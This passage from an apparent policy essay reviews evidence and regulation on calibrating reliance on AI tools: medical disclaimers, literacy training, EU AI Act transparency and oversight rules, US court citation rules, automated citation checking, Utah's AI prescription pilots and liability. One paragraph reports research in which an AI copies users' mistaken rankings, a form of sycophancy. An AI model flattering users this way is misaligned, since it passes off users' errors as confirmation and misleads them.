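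Some developers seem to have dropped medical disclaimers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers containing a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model, to 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo included disclaimers in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety.

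The researchers counted only statements that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice, not suggestions to see a doctor. They also tested the models through programming interfaces rather than consumer apps, which may add their own warnings. For medical images, they report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their result for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model that included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type.

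Other studies found far more disclaimers. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which covers models including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of text answers about back pain but only 28% of answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's responses to hip X-rays, although Sharma and colleagues had found almost none in its later 2024 versions. The studies used different definitions, prompts and ways of accessing the models, so the decline may not be as general as Sharma and colleagues' results suggest.

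The loss of disclaimers matters only if they help people decide. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found that models adjust disclaimers and referrals to the urgency of the question, which could make them more informative than a fixed sentence. But disclaimers that reflect urgency may not show which answers are wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between DeepSeek R1's disclaimers and the share of its answers that were potentially harmful, so a missing disclaimer didn't indicate that an answer was safe.

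### Training in AI literacy

Another approach is to train users instead of changing the interface. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a short workshop in one school improved how students handled an LLM's answers in a science task two days later. The researchers assigned students by class schedule, not at random, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability. They also did not test whether the improvement lasted longer.

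Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily make people feel better able to resist its influence. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned by playing the part of an LLM scored higher on AI literacy overall than a control group (55.22 against 51.44). But the two groups scored about the same on recognising AI persuasion (5.53 against 5.42) and on dealing with its influence (5.50 against 5.37).

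Training people to prompt an AI can also improve its advice. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items for a survival exercise and then discuss the ranking with an AI, both before and after such training. When people started with a poor ranking, the AI tended to give worse advice because it copied their mistakes. The training reduced the copying but did not end it. This complicates the recommendation to answer before consulting an AI, since the chatbot may repeat an answer that a person shares, which would look like confirmation.

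### Replication and real use

The best-replicated result, found with medical questions, meals, logic problems and jars of beans, is that hedges and added effort reduce acceptance of wrong answers. There is much less evidence that any interface change reliably widens the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers. Highlighting widened it for car measurements but hardly at all for logic problems, reminders widened it for logic problems but not for beans, and explanations helped with logic problems but not with visual puzzles. None of these studies repeated a successful design on the same task with new participants.

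Learning the correct answers has worked in several experiments, but most tools can't supply them.

Almost all the evidence comes from short sessions. Participants typically spent about 10 minutes in Bo and colleagues' experiment, 15 in Buçinca and colleagues' and 20 in Kim, Liao and colleagues'. Two remedies have been tried in classrooms, the literacy workshop and a disclaimer that reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance, according to an earlier study cited by Bo and colleagues. But even those results don't show what happens after months of daily use. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually turn out to be unfounded. The risk is especially high for a fixed reminder, because the more accurate the tool is, the more often the reminder follows a correct answer. An employer could test for alarm fatigue by giving the warning to randomly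 chosen staff for several months and planting a few known errors at the beginning and end.

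## Laws, professional rules and labels

Developers may have little commercial reason to add a warning that makes people like their product less. A law or professional rule can require one. It can also make a company disclose test results or expose a lawyer to a fine, which no change to a tool's interface can do. Measures can bring users' reliance on a tool closer to its reliability by telling them how reliable it is on their task, making its answers easier to check, or holding someone responsible for not checking them. The table briefly assesses the main measures in Europe and the United States.

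| Measure | Shows how reliable the tool is on the task? | Makes checking cheaper? | Makes someone answer for not checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice that a chatbot is an AI | No | No | No |
| EU accuracy information for high-risk systems | To the organisation, not the end user | No | No |
| EU human oversight | Partly, to the overseer | No | Weakly |
| Florida's rule on legal citations | No | No | Yes |
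| Draft US rule on AI evidence | To the judge | No | Yes |
| Automated citation checking | No | Yes | No |
| Utah's prescription-renewal pilots | To the regulator | No | Partly |

### Labels that say "this is AI"

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know from the start that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* presents this disclosure as a way for people to "calibrate their trust in the content".

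The notice can do little to help users match their trust to the tool's accuracy. Like a uniformly polished style, it accompanies both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help users tell them apart.

The notice helps someone who would otherwise think they were talking to a nurse. But it looks the same whether the AI is better than the nurse or much worse, so that person can't use it to decide whether to trust the answer more or less. In experiments, people have tended to trust advice slightly less when it had an AI label, even when a physician had checked it.

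Some labels are slightly more informative because they depend on whether a person has reviewed the text. Article 50 requires organisations to label AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless it has had human review or editorial control. Under California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message.

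Suppose 10% of a clinic's AI drafts contain an error, and reviewers correct half of those. Labelled, unreviewed messages will be wrong 10% of the time and unlabelled, reviewed ones 5% of the time, so the label is useful to patients. If busy doctors approve drafts without reading them closely, the two rates will be almost the same, and the missing label will reassure patients without good reason. The European Commission says that a superficial check, such as correcting the spelling, doesn't count as review, but readers can't see how carefully a message was checked.

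### Labels that state how reliable a tool is

A more useful label would show how often the tool is right. The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what providers of high-risk AI systems must tell the organisations that use them. This includes the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and how the provider measured it, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people.

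These requirements will reach few ordinary users. A hospital might receive the figures without passing them on to its doctors or patients, and the tests behind them need not involve real users. The "high-risk" category depends largely on a system's intended purpose, so it will usually exclude a general chatbot that someone asks about a rash. The Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

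Article 13 also doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set its starting date at 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as education and criminal justice, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. Legislators blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. The regulation also weakened organisations' duty to train staff. They previously had to ensure that staff were sufficiently AI-literate, but now only have to take measures to support AI literacy.

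The United States introduced a similar requirement for health software and then moved to abolish it. In January 2024 the health department's technology office, ONC, revised its certification rules to cover tools that support clinical decisions (ONC, 2024). Developers of certified software had to supply detailed information, known as a model card, about any predictive AI it included, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* then proposed removing this requirement, along with 34 of the 60 certification criteria. ONC has since issued a final rule that cuts certification requirements, so the model card requirement may not survive.

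Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited model cards' lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulation. The first reason deserves some weight. People rarely open a chatbot's sources, and a doctor with ten minutes for each patient is unlikely to study a technical document. But a lack of evidence that model cards help doesn't show that they are useless, and hospital purchasing committees may find them useful even if doctors never read them.

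Researchers have proposed shorter labels. In 2020 Sendak and colleagues at Duke University designed a one-page "model facts" label for clinical prediction tools, inspired by the labels on food and medicines. A label for a symptom-checking chatbot might look like this, with invented figures:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Choosing between emergency care, an appointment and self-care |
| People tested | 2,000 UK adults with new symptoms, few of them over 75 |
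| Results with users | 62% chose the right care, compared with 55% using their usual sources |
| Most serious error | In 8 of 200 emergencies, the user decided to wait |
| Not tested | Children, pregnancy, mental health |
| Version and date | Version 4.1, tested by an independent laboratory in September 2026 |

The results describe people using the chatbot because LLMs can do far better alone than with users. The comparison with usual sources matters because 62% sounds poor to a reader who doesn't know that people do worse without the tool. The label should also give the number of emergencies. Eight out of 200 is 4%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%.

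A single accuracy figure can correct someone's overall level of trust, but it can't show which answers are wrong. Separate figures for different tasks would help more. Suppose a legal tool answers 80 routine questions with 95% accuracy and 20 difficult ones with 60% accuracy. It makes 12 errors, eight of them on the difficult questions. A lawyer with time to check 20 answers who picked them at random would find two or three errors. If the label gave separate figures, the lawyer could check the 20 difficult answers instead and find eight errors.

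It is unclear how people would use accuracy figures on a label, since even a stated accuracy of 50% increased trust in one experiment. A regulator would therefore need to test the label on users before requiring it.

Another objection is practical, since developers may replace a model before anyone has finished testing it. Tests with simulated patients are faster, but in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues they did not predict well how real people would fare. If labels expired with each new version, they would often be blank, but if they stayed in place, they could describe a product that no longer exists. A compromise would be to repeat a small user trial after each major change and print its date prominently on the label.

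Testers could focus on the few uses that carry much of the risk, since chatbots have too many uses for anyone to test them all. Labelling the other uses "not tested" would still inform users. It may be harder to stop developers from gaming the tests. A developer can choose easy questions, train a model on the test or publish only the best of several attempts. Independent testers can prevent most of this by writing new questions and registering them in advance, if the developer gives them access. Thomson Reuters at first refused to let researchers test its Westlaw tool, so a labelling law would probably have to make access compulsory.

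### Duties to check

Other rules are meant to make people check AI output. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 14 takes effect on the same dates as Article 13.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt it will do much. It requires awareness of the bias, not prevention, and awareness didn't protect the Delaware lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. It also places the duty on the provider, who can change the software's design or add a warning about automation bias. But people's reliance also depends on working conditions the provider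 can't change, such as how much time a caseworker has for each file.

Enforcement would also be difficult. To prove that an official relied too much on an AI, a regulator would need to know what the official should have decided, and many official decisions have no clear right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the AI Act should refer to current research on automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14 has a stricter requirement that at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for policing and border control.

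Professional rules make the person who uses an AI tool responsible for checking it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, advises lawyers to understand what a tool can and can't do, and to verify its output as much as the tool and task require. This is sensible, but to decide how much to check, lawyers need to know how reliable the tool is on that task, and vendors rarely disclose this in a usable form.

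New York's court rule on AI, Part 161, requires lawyers and parties who use AI to understand its limitations and make sure their submissions contain no fictitious authorities (Black, 2026, *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*).

Florida courts used to rely partly on disclosure. The Seventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Artificial Intelligence Administrative Order*, for example, required anyone who used generative AI to say so on the face of the document and certify that they had checked it. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) replaced such local orders, effective 15 June 2026, and judges may no longer impose local requirements to disclose AI use. Instead, everyone who signs a filing, whether or not they have legal training, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Judges can respond to a false representation with anything from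 a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

Florida's new rule has two advantages over requiring people to disclose AI use. It covers people who don't realise they have used AI, as may have happened to the English prosecutor who cited a case from an internet search. It also appears to excuse fewer honest mistakes. Signers vouch that a document has good grounds only "to the best of" their knowledge, but the new line about legal authorities has no such qualification. As the rule is worded, a lawyer who cites a case invented by a chatbot breaks it even if they sincerely believed the case was real. It is less clear whether a real case that doesn't support the argument counts as "accurately cited".

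The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect well. Earlier penalties don't seem to have solved the problem. Liu and colleagues quote an Indiana federal judge who wrote in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". The judge's impression is informed, but it is based only on the people whom sanctions had failed to deter. Florida could provide better evidence, because some of its circuits required certification before June 2026 and others didn't. Researchers could check every citation in a random sample of filings from both groups, before and after the change.

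### When AI output is the evidence

Florida's rule covers legal arguments, but AI output can also appear as evidence. In US federal courts, experts who rely on an AI tool have to show that it is reliable, while other witnesses may not have to. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator, which no rule squarely prevents.

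The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) drafted Rule 707 to close the gap. Anyone offering such evidence would have to show that it came from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. This would normally require an expert, though in exceptional circumstances convincing tests showing a low error rate could be enough. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether the other side has enough information to challenge it.

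The draft comes closest of all these measures to addressing how reliable a tool is on the task at hand. A judge would consider that question before a jury sees the output. This matters because nobody can cross-examine a program, and a confident answer may impress jurors as much as it does other people.

But Rule 707 is a long way from becoming law. Most people who commented on an earlier version thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few saw no problem that needed a rule yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that such evidence was already appearing in court, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it, and planned to consult technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According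 to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### Making citations cheaper to check

A duty to check works better if checking is quick. Liu and colleagues tested whether LLMs could do the checking, using 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. Most were real excerpts from before LLMs were common, into which the researchers had inserted errors. They let GPT-5 search legal databases and the web before judging each citation.

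| Type of error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% |
| Citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| Real case that doesn't support the claim | 84.0% |
| Misquotation | 82.6% |
| Wrong page | 18.2% |
| All errors | 82.8% |

GPT-5 was nearly 20 percentage points worse without the searches. It found more than ten mistakes that the people who wrote the original briefs had missed. It did badly on page numbers because free databases often leave out the official ones, so a better model would have the same problem. GPT-5 is no longer current, and newer models may well do better on the other errors.

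A court would also need to know how often a checker flags genuine citations. Suppose a court screens 10,000 citations, of which 100 are false. If the checker catches 83 of the false citations and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones, it will flag 281 in total, and about 70% of those will be genuine. Clerks would still save a lot of work by looking up 281 citations instead of 10,000, but a judge who punished people based on a flag alone would often be wrong.

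Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could screen documents when people file them, and that chatbot companies could build citation checks into their free products. They also want courts to make all legal opinions free to read. In Canada, the free database CanLII already covers most court opinions, so a judge there can reasonably expect people without lawyers to confirm that a case exists.

Legal databases also make checking easier by labelling individual citations that might mislead. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis now place a notice on decisions that discuss unverified citations, and try not to link those citations. By June 2026, Lexis had counted 289 citations of *Mata v. Avianca* by other courts. Only one other court had cited *Varghese*, the invented case reproduced in that ruling, and it did so to explain the danger. The notices may have helped, although *Varghese*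 is so notorious that few judges would have mistaken it for a real case anyway.

### Utah's staged approach to renewing prescriptions

Another approach is to give an AI more freedom as its record grows. Utah is trying this with AI tools that renew prescriptions. In a pilot run by the company Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician to review the first 250 requests before the pharmacy receives them, and the AI's decisions must match the physician's more than 98% of the time. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after the pharmacy receives them, and the match must exceed 99%. After that, physicians check only a random sample each month.

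This resembles the feedback that helped people adjust their reliance in experiments, but it covers more cases and an expert judges them. With a limited number of cases, it can still miss rare mistakes. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one request in 1,000, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 requests will include no such mistake, and a 29% chance that the first 1,250 will include none.

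An AI that disagreed with physicians in 3% of cases would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage. It would almost certainly fail the second, but by then some patients would have taken drugs that a physician would have refused them.

High agreement can also be misleading. If physicians would approve 99.5% of requests, a program that approved everything would probably pass both stages even though it couldn't recognise an unsafe renewal. The state could avoid this by reporting separately how often the AI refuses the requests that physicians would refuse. Physicians may also agree too readily if they see the AI's decision before making their own.

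The same problem affects a claim by Doctronic, which runs another of the renewal pilots. The company says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). In this pilot, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board argued that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. This harm could easily go undetected in agreement rates, because a physician who sees only the same information as the AI may approve a renewal that an examination would have ruled out. Utah requires Legion to submit monthly reports that include complaints and harm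 to patients, which should eventually provide better evidence than agreement alone.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

Liability law can give companies a reason to make their tools more reliable, or at least to describe them honestly. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why the passenger should have known that one part of the site was more accurate than another. It made sense for the airline to pay because it could correct the chatbot more easily than each customer could check it.

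Courts have penalised lawyers who filed citations fabricated by AI. This is fair in most cases, because lawyers are trained to check citations and have the means to do so. But if only users are penalised, AI vendors have less reason to reduce errors or to avoid promises such as "hallucination-free", and if only vendors are penalised, users have less reason to check.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and will apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. People will be able to claim for injury or damaged property, but not for purely financial losses such as those from bad legal advice. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so it is uncertain whether a chatbot's wrong answer would count as a defect.

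Liability also depends on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to the tool. A patient who is falsely reassured by a chatbot may never learn of the mistake. Companies could respond to the risk of lawsuits by adding a warning to every answer, which would protect them in court but wouldn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

Liability could even discourage companies from running trials with real users, because a company that finds its chatbot misleads people has produced evidence for a future claim against it. To address this, regulators could commission the trials themselves and publish the results. The law could also reduce a company's liability if it had paid for independent trials and acted on the results.
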